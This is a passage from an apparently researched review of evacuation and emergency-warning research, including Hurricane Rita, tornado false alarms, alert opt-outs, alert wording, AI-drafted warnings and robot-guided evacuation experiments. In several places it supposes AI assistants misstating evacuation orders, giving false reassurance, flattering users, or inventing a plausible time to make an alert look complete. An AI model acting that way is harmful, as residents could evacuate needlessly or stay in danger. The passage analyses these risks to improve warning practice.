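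For 3.7 million evacuees, 90 to 107 deaths is a rate of 2.4 to 2.9 per 100,000. That is close to the 2 per 100,000 assumed for healthy residents in the earlier example of when leaving does more good than harm. But this rate is an average, and the risk was spread unevenly among evacuees.

In the worst single event, a bus taking 44 assisted-living residents and nursing staff from Bellaire, near Houston, to Dallas caught fire, and 23 people died. The federal investigators' summary appears in US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 23, Nursing Home Evacuee's Bus Burns, Hurricane Rita, TX*. The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations* describes school and charter buses carrying nursing home residents who depended on oxygen tanks and other medical devices. Most of the residents arrived exhausted but otherwise unharmed.

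Rita showed that an evacuation can kill more people than the storm. With hindsight, many of the evacuees around Houston would have been safer at home, and the frailest had the most to gain from staying. But a death rate for frail evacuees in general can't be estimated from one fire, and counts of evacuation deaths don't show how many of those people would have died that week if they had stayed. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing care homes that moved their residents with similar homes that stayed open over the same weeks.

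The original order can still be justified, because Wednesday's forecast showed the storm heading for Galveston. Had that forecast been correct, the surge could have killed many of the people who stayed on the coast. The avoidable harm came largely from people who left without needing to and slowed the journey for everyone.

### What carries over to advice from AI

None of the surveys described here measured evacuation prompted by a chatbot, and nearly all predate chatbots built on large language models. Any conclusions about AI advice must therefore be inferred from how people respond to officials, neighbors and the news.

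Baker's finding about people who *believed* they had heard an order applies most directly to AI assistants, because residents can act as though they are under an order when they aren't. If an assistant turns "residents of Zone A should leave" into "your county is under an evacuation order," a reader in Zone C may react much as she would to a real order. A test that checks only whether the assistant had information about the order would easily miss this error.

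Vague advice could do the same even if nothing in it is false. Suppose an assistant tells everyone who asks that people in flood-prone homes should consider leaving early. This might be sensible for many of them, but like the Houston mayor's appeal, it leaves each listener to decide who is included, and frightened people may well include themselves. A developer who adds such a line to guard against false reassurance could increase overcompliance.

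A more persuasive source may also increase needed and needless departures together. In a hypothetical city, 10,000 people live inside the evacuation zone and 90,000 live outside it. Without an AI assistant, 60 percent of those inside and 10 percent of those outside leave, which puts 15,000 people on the road. A persuasive assistant raises those rates to 70 and 15 percent, so 1,000 more people leave who need to and 4,500 more leave who don't. The rate rises by twice as many percentage points inside the zone, but most of the extra departures are needless because far more people live outside it. Whether the additional 1,000 people from inside the zone are better off depends on how much traffic the road can carry.

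These departures could spread to people who don't use the assistant. Seeing others leave predicts evacuation nearly as strongly as an official warning does. Neighbors who see a family packing its car can't tell that a chatbot prompted it, and may take it as a sign that they should leave too.

The surveys also suggest that an assistant could do better than a broadcast at correcting people who misjudge their own risk, as some Floridians did before Irma. It could look up a resident's address on the official zone map and, if it had reliable information about both the zone and her house, tell her that she is outside the surge zone and that the house should withstand the expected wind. This might reduce needless departures without discouraging necessary ones. The address lookup would have to be accurate, since a mistake could keep someone at home inside the zone.

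It is unknown how strongly people would respond to a chatbot's evacuation advice. In the surveys, evacuation correlates with official warnings and with seeing neighbors leave, but hardly at all with general reliance on the media, and a chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Residents might treat its answer as an official order if it passes one on, but give advice it generates itself no more weight than a television commentator's opinion.

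A survey after the next large evacuation could begin to settle this by asking whether people consulted an AI system, what it told them and whether they had already decided to leave. Many people could also show the interviewer their chatbot conversation with the time of each answer, an advantage over earlier surveys, since few people can produce a record of what a neighbor told them. Researchers could then compare the advice with the official orders in force when it was given and with the time the household left.

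## Studies of false alarms and frequent alerts

People who leave home because of a false alarm may ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, or false alarm effect. Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, where forecasters issue many warnings and about three in four are false alarms.

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false. A county where 15 of 20 warnings were false has a ratio of 75 percent.

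### Casualty records

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined whether false alarms were linked to tornado deaths and injuries in the US from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different false alarm ratios, adjusting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The effect remained when they defined the areas and time periods differently.

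Casualty counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but the study didn't measure whether people ignored warnings. Tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be hard to escape, perhaps because they form quickly or at night, and the adjustment may not fully account for this.

### Two surveys that disagree

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) wrote that earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had mostly found no cry-wolf effect. To look for the effect in what people did, they telephoned households in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, and completed 804 interviews. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part.

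Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio above 50 percent. After adjustment for other factors, a county's ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. But people in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take shelter or respond in any other way.

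Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35 percent a warning without good cause, and 7 percent a test or malfunction. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a warning has proved false, so people have to judge for themselves.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states online in the summer of 2016. Respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39 percent on average, while the actual ratio in their counties averaged about 87 percent. People's estimates were unrelated to the actual ratio. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in their county predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning.

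The table converts both sets of published coefficients to the same scale, the change in the odds of acting when a county's false alarm ratio rises by ten percentage points. If half the residents would otherwise act, an 18 percent drop in the odds means about 45 percent would act.

| Survey and action | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues, any action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
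| Trainor and colleagues, sheltering instead of doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −22% |
| Lim and colleagues, first pair of surveys, any action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, second pair of surveys, any action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The ranges for "any action" barely meet, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the disagreement. However, the ranges for the telephone survey are probably too narrow. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the survey is comparing 17 places, no matter how many people answered in each. In Tulsa and Denver, the warning the interviewers asked about was itself a false alarm, which would have raised the local ratio. Residents there may have done nothing because they saw no tornado.

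The surveys also measured different behavior. The telephone interviewers asked about one recent storm and recorded sheltering separately from other responses. The online survey counted any physical response, including collecting supplies, and its respondents may have been recalling much older storms. If false alarms mainly discourage sheltering, the online survey could have missed the effect.

People in the online survey who thought false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to say they had acted. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

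When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55 percent said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. These are only intentions, but they suggest that a false alarm might lengthen milling without making people refuse to act. If a tornado is minutes away, that delay could be as dangerous as refusing to act.

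Both surveys are evidence against the simplest version of the cry-wolf theory, in which people keep track of false alarms and discount later warnings accordingly, because respondents' estimates were too far from the real false-alarm ratios. A smaller effect may still exist, and the casualty records suggest that it could lead to deaths.

### What a cry-wolf effect would change

The earlier rule was to act when the chance of the hazard, *p*, exceeds *C/L*, where *C* is the harm of acting and *L* is the harm that acting prevents. That rule leaves out any effect on later warnings. Suppose a false alarm causes future harm *F* by weakening the response to the next warning. Warning people then causes harm *C*, plus *F* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is better to warn when *p* > (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*).

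In the invented flood example, the threshold for healthy residents was 2/200, or 1 percent. If each false alarm also led to 2 later deaths per 100,000, the threshold would be 4/202, or about 2 percent. An official should then tolerate fewer false alarms, but would still have to tolerate a great many.

None of these studies measures *F* directly. Researchers also give forecasters different advice. Lim and colleagues say that forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning should issue it. Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The article reports that forecasters have raised their threshold for warning, and now miss more tornadoes and give less notice. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that trading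 one for the other would not save lives. Lim and colleagues cite research linking both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service.

### The order to evacuate Connecticut

At 2:10 p.m. on February 1, 2005, television and radio stations in Connecticut broadcast an order to evacuate the entire state. An emergency management employee had entered the wrong code for a scheduled test. Officials took more than an hour to issue a correction. State police said they received no calls about the message, but some local police departments did, according to Firehouse's *Mistake Calls for Evacuation of Connecticut* (2005).

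Researchers later surveyed residents and found that 11 percent had received the warning while it was on the air. Of those, 63 percent were only a little concerned or not concerned at all. The most common response was to change the channel to look for confirmation, while others looked outside or asked neighbors. Only 1 percent of those who heard the order tried to leave the state, which amounts to about one in 900 Connecticut residents.

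People who stayed said that the message didn't describe a specific threat, didn't give a location more specific than the whole state, and didn't match what they could see around them. Another channel might have carried the same false order, but a quiet street was independent evidence. An assistant connected only to the official alert feed could have confirmed the order, but one that also searched the news might have raised doubts.

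This mistake was easy to catch, but residents might not have caught a false order that named a plausible chemical leak and three towns. The case also doesn't show how people responded to the next alert. Connecticut broadcast another message in error in 2012, and officials again received few calls from the public, according to The Day's *Emergency Alert System broadcast sent in error* (2012). The low number of calls doesn't show whether anyone remembered the first mistake.

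Evidence from other false alerts is often just as indirect. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, one resident said he would "think twice before acting on any future advisory," according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018). This is a stated intention, and only his response to a later alert could show whether he followed it.

### Over-alerting and opting out

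People who are tired of alerts can also switch them off. Phones do not confirm receipt of Wireless Emergency Alerts, so officials have to ask people whether an alert arrived. *Alerting the Nation* (2024) describes a national survey that RAND conducted immediately after the 2023 nationwide test. About 91 percent of adults with working cell phones received the test, according to The Alerting Authority, a podcast about public warnings, but a weather warning would not reach people who had switched off that type of alert.

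*Désactiver les alertes d'urgence sans fil* (Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic, 2026) reports that 17 percent of the 80,171 respondents in the RAND survey said they had turned off alerts. The share was below 5 percent in six states and reached 29.5 percent in Texas.

Texas also issues the most AMBER Alerts, which ask the public to help find abducted children. It issued 54 in 2024, while second-place California issued 16, according to CBS News Texas' *The Amber Alert has a problem*. Texas usually sends them to the whole state, so a phone in El Paso may sound for a child missing in Texarkana, on the far side of Texas. Texans switched off AMBER Alerts more often than any other type, but they also switched off weather and other threat alerts at higher rates, which the RAND researchers described as an apparent "spillover effect." Other states that had issued many AMBER Alerts also had high opt-out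 rates.

This pattern doesn't prove that frequent alerts made people opt out, since states differ in many other ways. Sutton told a congressional subcommittee that researchers do not know whether fatigue is why people opt out (*Effective Alerts and Warnings*, 2025).

Sutton and Wood (2025), in *Opting Out*, asked emergency managers and members of the public what over-alerting and warning fatigue meant to them. Douvinet and colleagues report sample sizes of 122 managers and 2,204 members of the public. Respondents attributed fatigue to the frequency, relevance and content of alerts. They described mental strain, stress and the tiring work of repeatedly deciding whether to act. The consequences they named were becoming numb to alerts, complaining and opting out. The study documents how people explain fatigue, but it can't show how much each cause contributes.

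Official counts make it hard to judge whether people receive too many alerts. Romania sent 7,158 mobile alerts in 2023 and 2024, 85 percent of them about bears, while France sent 59. But Douvinet and colleagues know of only one study, by RAND, that has measured how many people opt out, so it is unclear whether Romanians switch off their alerts more often than the French. People may also receive more alerts than officials send. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) acknowledged that some phones sounded several times in one night during a tsunami event, although the emergency agency had issued only two alerts.

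The content of alerts is easier for officials to fix. Sutton reports that only 8.5 percent of the Wireless Emergency Alerts from 2012 to 2022 included all five recommended elements: the source, the hazard, the location, the time and what to do. A poor alert can also keep other agencies from reaching people. If a resident switches alerts off after one state sends a badly written one at midnight, she won't receive another state's emergency alerts when she travels there.

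### Small alarms from AI assistants

None of these studies tested an AI system, so applying them to assistants is conjecture. But an assistant could easily produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 residents ask an assistant about the weather on 50 nights a year, and only one of those nights is dangerous. It warns everyone on the dangerous night and wrongly alarms 5 percent of them, an invented figure, on each of the other 49. That makes 1,000 correct warnings and 2,450 false ones, a false alarm ratio of 71 percent, which is close to that of tornado warnings. An assistant with poor instructions could do much worse, as Fadurudeen's control cases showed.

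The Weather Service can calculate its ratio because it records when and where each warning applied. An assistant's alarms are spread across private conversations, so usually only the developer could count them. Many would also be hard to classify, because users may disagree about whether "you may want to keep a bag packed" is a warning or routine advice.

It is also unknown whether false alarms from an assistant would weaken people's response to official alerts. The closest evidence is the apparent spillover from AMBER Alerts to weather alerts, but both arrive through the same system. One Texan told CBS News Texas that people might have acted differently one night if they had known the alarm was for dangerous weather and not, perhaps, an AMBER Alert. A chatbot's reply is much harder to confuse with an official alert. After several needless warnings, a resident might simply stop asking the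 chatbot about storms. Distrust seems more likely to spread to official alerts if the assistant attributes its own warning to the Weather Service, because the resident may then blame the agency for a warning it never issued.

The opt-out figures give developers another reason to care about false reassurance. Many people have turned off their alerts, as the river-town resident had, and they may not get an official message that contradicts a chatbot's mistake.

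An assistant might also limit the damage from official false alarms. Douvinet and colleagues recommend that authorities explain why a false alarm happened. With access to the Weather Service's records, an assistant could tell a resident, for example, that last night's tornado touched down two miles outside the warned area. She might then see the warning as a near miss and take the next one seriously. Researchers could test this by giving the explanation to a random half of the residents who ask, then comparing how the two groups respond to the next warning.

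## Experiments on the wording and the author of a warning

In surveys of past disasters, the danger varied along with the warning, which makes their effects hard to separate. Experiments avoid this problem by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of a warning about the same danger. If the groups respond differently, the version is the likely cause. Most of these experiments vary the wording. A smaller number of newer ones vary the stated author by telling some people that an AI system produced the text.

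### The five elements of a complete warning

*A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023), a study of 6,080 messages, found that only 8.5 percent of US phone alerts contained all five recommended elements. Olson breaks this figure down by alert length in a presentation of the same title, based on the same data.

| Element | The resident's question | Share of 90-character alerts | Share of 360-character alerts |
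|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Am I at risk? | 81.2% | 91.5% |
| Hazard, by name | What is happening? | 70.3% | 80.6% |
| Guidance | What should I do? | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Time | When will it happen, and when must I act? | 32.8% | 53.5% |
| Source | Who is telling me this? | 26.6% | 52.1% |
| All five | | 2.9% | 21.1% |

The study left out missing-person alerts, tests, updates, messages in Spanish and everything from the National Weather Service. The 8.5 percent figure therefore describes alerts from bodies such as county emergency offices and doesn't apply to the flash flood warning in the river town. The study counted each distinct message once, whether it went to one neighborhood or a whole state.

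The rates in the table suggest that omissions are spread across writers in general. If every writer included each element at random at those rates, multiplying the five rates gives 3 percent complete alerts in the short format and 18 percent in the long one, close to the real figures. Complete alerts would be more common if a large group of careful writers always included everything. A careful minority could still go unnoticed in the short format, where including one element leaves less room for the others.

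### Length, and which element is missing

Longer alerts are more often complete, but the agencies that use them may also have better-trained writers, so researchers have to show people messages to find out whether length itself matters. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, tested messages for the Department of Homeland Security when alerts were still limited to 90 characters. Their methods included focus groups, interviews and surveys after real incidents, according to Government Technology's *Longer Messages Are Needed for Wireless Emergency Alerts*. They found that 90-character alerts led to milling and were not enough to convince people to protect themselves.

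The same six researchers published a 2016 article on how people interpret phone alerts about an unfamiliar hazard. Sutton cites it as evidence that short alerts delay action because they are incomplete. Focus groups and interviews are good at revealing what confuses people but can't measure how many minutes the confusion delays them. Still, the findings agree with those of the later experiment by Wood and colleagues, in which longer alerts made people less inclined to seek confirmation.

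All five elements can fit into 90 characters, as in this 82-character message: "Riverside Co: ammonia leak N of Hwy 54, W of I-49. Go inside NOW and shut windows." But this leaves no room to explain what ammonia does to people or why they shouldn't drive away from it, and people are reluctant to follow an instruction without a reason.

A later experiment by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, reported in *Content Mapping*, compared a complete message with versions that each omitted one element (the source, hazard, location, time or guidance), for both a wildfire and a chemical release. The measures included understanding, belief, trust in the sender and the urge to look for more information. The effect of an omission depended on which element was missing and on the hazard. A tool that only counts how many of the five elements are present would miss these differences because it would treat every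 omission as equally serious.

### Terms that residents don't understand

An alert can be complete and still be hard to understand. Some US agencies announce wildfire evacuations as levels 1, 2 and 3. Neighboring jurisdictions may call the same stages "Ready," "Set" and "Go," or use "voluntary" and "mandatory" evacuation, or "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order." An evacuation warning means that people should prepare to leave, and an evacuation order means that they should leave now. Sutton reports that in a 2025 study she co-wrote with Walpole and others, a significant portion of respondents could not tell what these two terms required. Sutton, Walpole and Olson recommend in *Lost in Translation* that agencies nationwide replace such terms with a named hazard and a direct instruction.

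This is a problem for AI assistants that answer questions about official alerts. An assistant that repeats "an evacuation warning is in effect" is accurate but leaves many residents unsure what to do. One that paraphrases has to know what the term means in that county. Paraphrasing a warning as "you need to leave" causes people to evacuate when they don't have to, and paraphrasing an order as "get ready to leave" delays people who should already have left.

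*The Warning Lexicon*, by Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2024), collects ready-made warning content, with 112 statements of protective action for 48 hazards. FEMA's Message Design Dashboard, which Sutton co-designed, uses content of this kind.

*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested the Lexicon against current practice for blackouts, law enforcement incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical releases. Participants saw a Lexicon message, a typical message that was incomplete, or a typical message that had all five elements. The Lexicon message did best on understanding, belief and people's confidence that they could follow its instructions.

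The comparison with the complete message is more informative because both messages had all five elements, so the advantage must come from how the Lexicon phrases and orders them. Several of the researchers also created the Lexicon, so an independent team should repeat the test.

### A poor alert, rewritten

Snair and colleagues give an example of a bad alert, written for a simulated train derailment in the fictional Riverside County, Missouri. At about 370 characters, it is slightly too long for a phone alert. It contains all five elements and would probably count as complete in a study like Olson's.

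| Element | Wording in the alert | Problem for a resident |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "RCEMA" | Few people know the abbreviation |
| Hazard | "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT," "Anhydrous Ammonia (NH3)" | No mention of what the gas does |
| Location | "sectors 7A & 7B, generally N of Highway 54 & W of I-49" | Residents don't know the sectors, and "generally" leaves the edge unclear |
| Time | "08:15," "immediately" | Clear, but "immediately" comes late in the message |
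| Guidance | "initiate SIP protocols" | "SIP" means "shelter in place," and the alert doesn't explain how to do it |

Here is the same warning in plain language, in 326 characters:

> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking ammonia, a gas that can burn your lungs and kill. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors NOW. Shut windows and doors. Turn off fans, heating and air conditioning. Do not try to leave. Stay inside until we send a new message. Sent 8:15 AM.

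A resident can act on this without looking anything up. But the rewrite added facts about ammonia and ventilation that were not in the original, and these need to come from someone who knows the subject. It also dropped "generally," which turned a rough boundary into an exact one. A family living just south of Highway 54 might conclude that they are safe, when the original writer may have meant to include them. Whoever approves the text has to compare it with the incident map, because a mistake in the boundary would not be obvious from the wording.

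### The case for letting AI write the draft

The strongest argument for AI drafting is the low standard of current alerts. More than nine in ten of the alerts that Olson and colleagues studied lacked at least one element, and the experiments suggest that incomplete or technical messages cause delays. A language model can turn an official's notes into plain sentences within seconds. *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*, by the consulting firm Guidehouse, describes a model instructed to include the Lexicon's elements and keep to the character limits for phones and broadcasts. The setup also checked whether the user had left out information, so that gaps could be found before the alert went out.

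Training every writer is an alternative, but a slow one. Sutton's team taught more than 500 emergency managers to use the Dashboard, and tests before and after the course showed significant improvement. The contract ended in May 2025. Many alerting authorities have several people who can send an alert, and current rules require little practice in writing one. Software is available at any hour, including to people who took a course years ago.

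AI could also help with messages that busy staff never get around to sending. In *Are We Safe Yet?*, Walpole, Sutton and Olson (2025) compared people who received a follow-up after an alert with people who didn't. Those who received one found the messages easier to understand and act on, felt less fear and anger, and thought the agency was more credible. Follow-ups that explained how the incident ended or what to do next worked better on many measures than those that only gave the alert's status. A model could draft the follow-up while staff are still dealing with the incident.

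The weak point in this argument is that experts wrote the wording that the experiments tested. The results support complete, plain messages, which can come from a fill-in template as well as from a model. *Planning for Wildfire*, from the Fire Adapted Communities Learning Network, offers a wildfire template that uses 228 characters and leaves 132 for the missing details. The template includes the reason to leave and the words "EVACUATE NOW."

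Missing information is also easier to notice in a template than in a warning written by a model. About 61 percent of the alerts in Olson's data did not include a time, and in some cases the writer may not have known it. A blank space in a template makes the gap obvious to the writer. A model instructed to include all five elements might make up a plausible time, and the finished alert would look better than an accurate but incomplete one. It would also score higher on a count of elements, and automated scoring of model-written warnings can have the same weakness.

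Combining a model with vetted templates seems more promising than using either alone. The model could ask the official for missing facts, select the relevant vetted statements and fit them to each channel without changing their wording. It would write its own text only where no vetted text exists, and mark those sentences for the person who approves the alert. A template alone may work nearly as well for a wildfire or a flood. The model should help most in unusual incidents that no template covers, but its knowledge is also hardest to check in those incidents.

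### Warnings that come from an AI system

People might discount even a well-written draft because a machine produced it. The closest evidence comes from *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, which describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When the two agreed, trust and the intention to take protective action were higher still. When they disagreed, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

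The last result suggests that if the woman in the river town had seen both the flash flood warning and the chatbot's false reassurance, she would have favored the warning. People who have switched off their alerts may have only the chatbot's answer, so an assistant should always point to the official source. People who follow the more severe message will also follow a chatbot's false alarm over a correct official message that their street is safe.

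Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, surveyed 619 people in China and compared warnings from AI, from experts and from both. Each kind significantly affected how people prepared for disasters, but the combination had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects. Bian and colleagues attribute this to information fatigue, but a simpler explanation is that the two warnings persuade many of the same people. If each warning alone would persuade 30 people in 100, both together will persuade fewer than 60 because of this overlap, even without fatigue. The study is therefore weak evidence against sending a second warning. The influence of the AI warnings also varied substantially with education, so an average could hide large differences between groups.

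### Telling people that AI wrote it

The Chinese experiments compare AI with the government as sources of a warning. An agency that uses AI to draft a warning is in a different position, because the warning still comes from the agency. The agency has to decide whether to mention the AI.

The most relevant test, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), was an experiment with 1,500 people that used public health messages. Disclosing that AI had generated a message made it less credible, and people retained 17 percent less of the information, but their trust in the institution did not fall. If people found out only afterward that AI had generated the message, they thought the source much less trustworthy and less open. Readers of professional-quality messages did not suspect AI unless someone told them.

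This matters for agencies whose staff use chatbots without permission, because residents could also find out afterward that a chatbot was used. They would then be less likely to believe the agency's next warning. On the other hand, a 17 percent loss of information is serious if people forget which road is open. The participants were reading about health, though, and people who fear for their lives may read more carefully.

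Other experiments find smaller effects or none. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label. By contrast, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* reports that students, about 20 years old on average, rated identical company statements as less credible when they thought AI had written them.

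These findings can be reconciled if a label changes people's opinion of a message more than it changes the message's influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no significant difference to any of their opinions of it. Banners that warned of its flattery lowered their moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. This is a small effect, meaning that a randomly chosen person who hadn't seen the warning would be more trusting than one who had about 55 percent of the time. The banners had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

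This suggests that a line such as "AI can make mistakes" in a disaster assistant offers little protection against a wrong instruction. It also suggests that officials needn't fear that a label will make people ignore a correct one. Both inferences come from conversations that involved no physical danger.

A label for an emergency alert might work better if it mentions human review. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports on a survey of communication professionals and the public in the United States and Britain. The public wanted to know when AI had helped to create a crisis message, and clear disclosure increased their trust, especially when the message also highlighted human oversight. This seems to contradict the health experiment, but the disclosures differed, and people who say in a survey that they value openness may still trust a labeled message less.

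An alert may also lack room for a disclosure. "Written with AI and checked by staff." takes up 37 characters, and the rewritten ammonia alert has 34 left. An agency could put the disclosure on its website instead, where few people would see it during an emergency but a reporter could find it later.

In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, an explicit AI label lowered the trustworthiness of the source by 0.60 points, and a viewer's suspicion that AI had made the image was associated with a drop of 0.62. A map or graphic that looks artificial could therefore hurt an agency's credibility even without an AI label.

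### Chatbots and advertisements about preparing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a disaster preparedness chatbot in *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*. They recruited 441 Floridians, in roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White residents. Participants imagined that forecasters expected a hurricane in the coming weeks, then spent an average of almost seven minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4 playing a state emergency worker. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot spoke formally or informally and, for Black and Hispanic participants, whether it adapted its language and advice to the participant's community.

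People rated the chatbot highly credible, at 5.92 out of 7 on average. The formal version scored a full point lower on friendliness, but formality directly raised credibility by 0.58 points. However, each extra point of friendliness was associated with 0.45 more points of credibility, so the loss of friendliness offsets most of that gain. Multiplying the coefficients leaves the formal tone a net advantage of about 0.13 points. Each point of credibility was associated with 0.19 points on the preparedness scale, so the formal tone's effect on preparedness through credibility is only about 0.02 points. Zhao and colleagues advise agencies to use a mainly formal tone, but on these figures the choice makes very little difference.

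Cultural tailoring also had a modest effect. Black and Hispanic participants rated the tailored chatbot's information 3.73 out of 5 for relevance to their community, against 3.38 for the generic version, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations.

The links between credibility and preparedness are correlations, because participants answered all the questions in one session. Someone who already felt ready for hurricanes may have liked the chatbot more. Since everyone used a GPT-4 chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot worked better than a leaflet or nothing at all.

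Participants who found the chatbot more credible were also more likely to say that they would look for information from government agencies, which bears on the worry that people will stop checking once they trust an assistant. Agencies would want people to check when a hurricane is weeks away. In a flash flood, checking would use up time, or people might not check because the chatbot seems to have answered everything.

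The study in Austin came a little closer to measuring real behavior. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, researchers at the University of Texas first surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about emergencies, government and AI. In February 2025 they ran Facebook ads about emergency preparedness, some written by AI and others by people, and recorded clicks, comments and likes. The AI-written ads caused more concern and the human-written ones made people feel safer, but people often found the AI-written ads more credible.

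The team saw the extra concern as an advantage, since people who feel safe have little reason to prepare. That may be true of preparedness ads in February, but in a live warning, extra concern could also lead people outside the evacuation zone to evacuate. Texas Connect doesn't report the number of viewers or the size of the differences. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees which ad, so the audiences may have differed from the start. People who click on an ad about frozen pipes also may not go on to wrap their pipes.

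*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the answers made users more skeptical. An agency therefore can't use a high credibility rating, like the one in Florida, to judge whether residents would notice a mistake.

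At a media research conference in July 2025, a team in Hong Kong outlined an experiment that varies both the author and the accuracy of a warning. The design has 420 participants view a simulated social media feed with an evacuation instruction for an approaching hurricane. The post comes from either an AI system or a person, and gives either the correct shelter or a wrong address and route. The researchers expected people to find the AI's post less credible and to lose more trust in the AI when it was wrong, but the outline contains no results.

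The experiment deliberately uses an address that local people can easily tell is wrong. It can therefore measure how harshly people judge an AI mistake they have spotted, and whether they say they would still follow the post. A visitor, or a resident whose usual shelter has closed, would not be able to tell that the address was wrong and might drive there.

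## Experiments on following a machine's directions

Most experiments on wording recorded what people thought of a warning or said they would do about it. Robotics researchers have observed what people do by setting off a smoke alarm and having a robot point the way out. A pointing robot is far simpler than a chatbot, but people face a similar choice between following the machine and relying on whatever else they know, with little time to check.

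### The Georgia Tech experiment

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people encounter a robot twice, first when it led them to a conference room and then during a simulated fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Most of the volunteers were college students, and nobody told them that an emergency was coming. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was brightly colored and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It took an efficient route to the conference room for half of the participants, but for the other half it entered the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

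The participants then closed the door, filled out a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs.

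All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it.

The experiment's 13 followers are enough to rule out widespread refusal in that corridor, but too few to rule out a sizable minority who would have refused. If one person in five would ignore a robot that had just gotten lost, 13 people in a row would still follow it in about one of every 18 such experiments. That would happen in only one of every 8,192 if half of people would ignore it.

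### The broken robot and the dark room

Another 16 volunteers took part in exploratory versions with more obvious failures. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* reports groups of five for an immobilized robot and six for incorrect guidance, which leaves five for a third version, in which the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down.

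In the incorrect-guidance version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Some of the six participants followed its directions anyway, and most did not leave by the safe way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail "followed or stood by" it. All 13 in the main experiment followed, so 14 of the 16 in the exploratory versions either followed or stood by. Combining the two responses makes the result harder to interpret. Standing by a robot could be fatal in a real fire, but a person who does so may be confused or waiting for better directions rather than trusting the robot.

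### Was it overtrust?

The main experiment is weaker evidence of overtrust than the paper's title suggests. The smoke was in the hallway people had entered through, so walking away from it toward a back exit was reasonable, whoever pointed the way. Both groups met a robot, so the comparison can't show how many people would have gone to the back exit without one.

According to Wagner's slides, evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in. If that habit holds in a smoky campus corridor, the robot probably changed where people went. The dark room trial is a better test of overtrust because the robot's direction was plainly bad, but it had only six participants.

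Wagner and colleagues considered several explanations:

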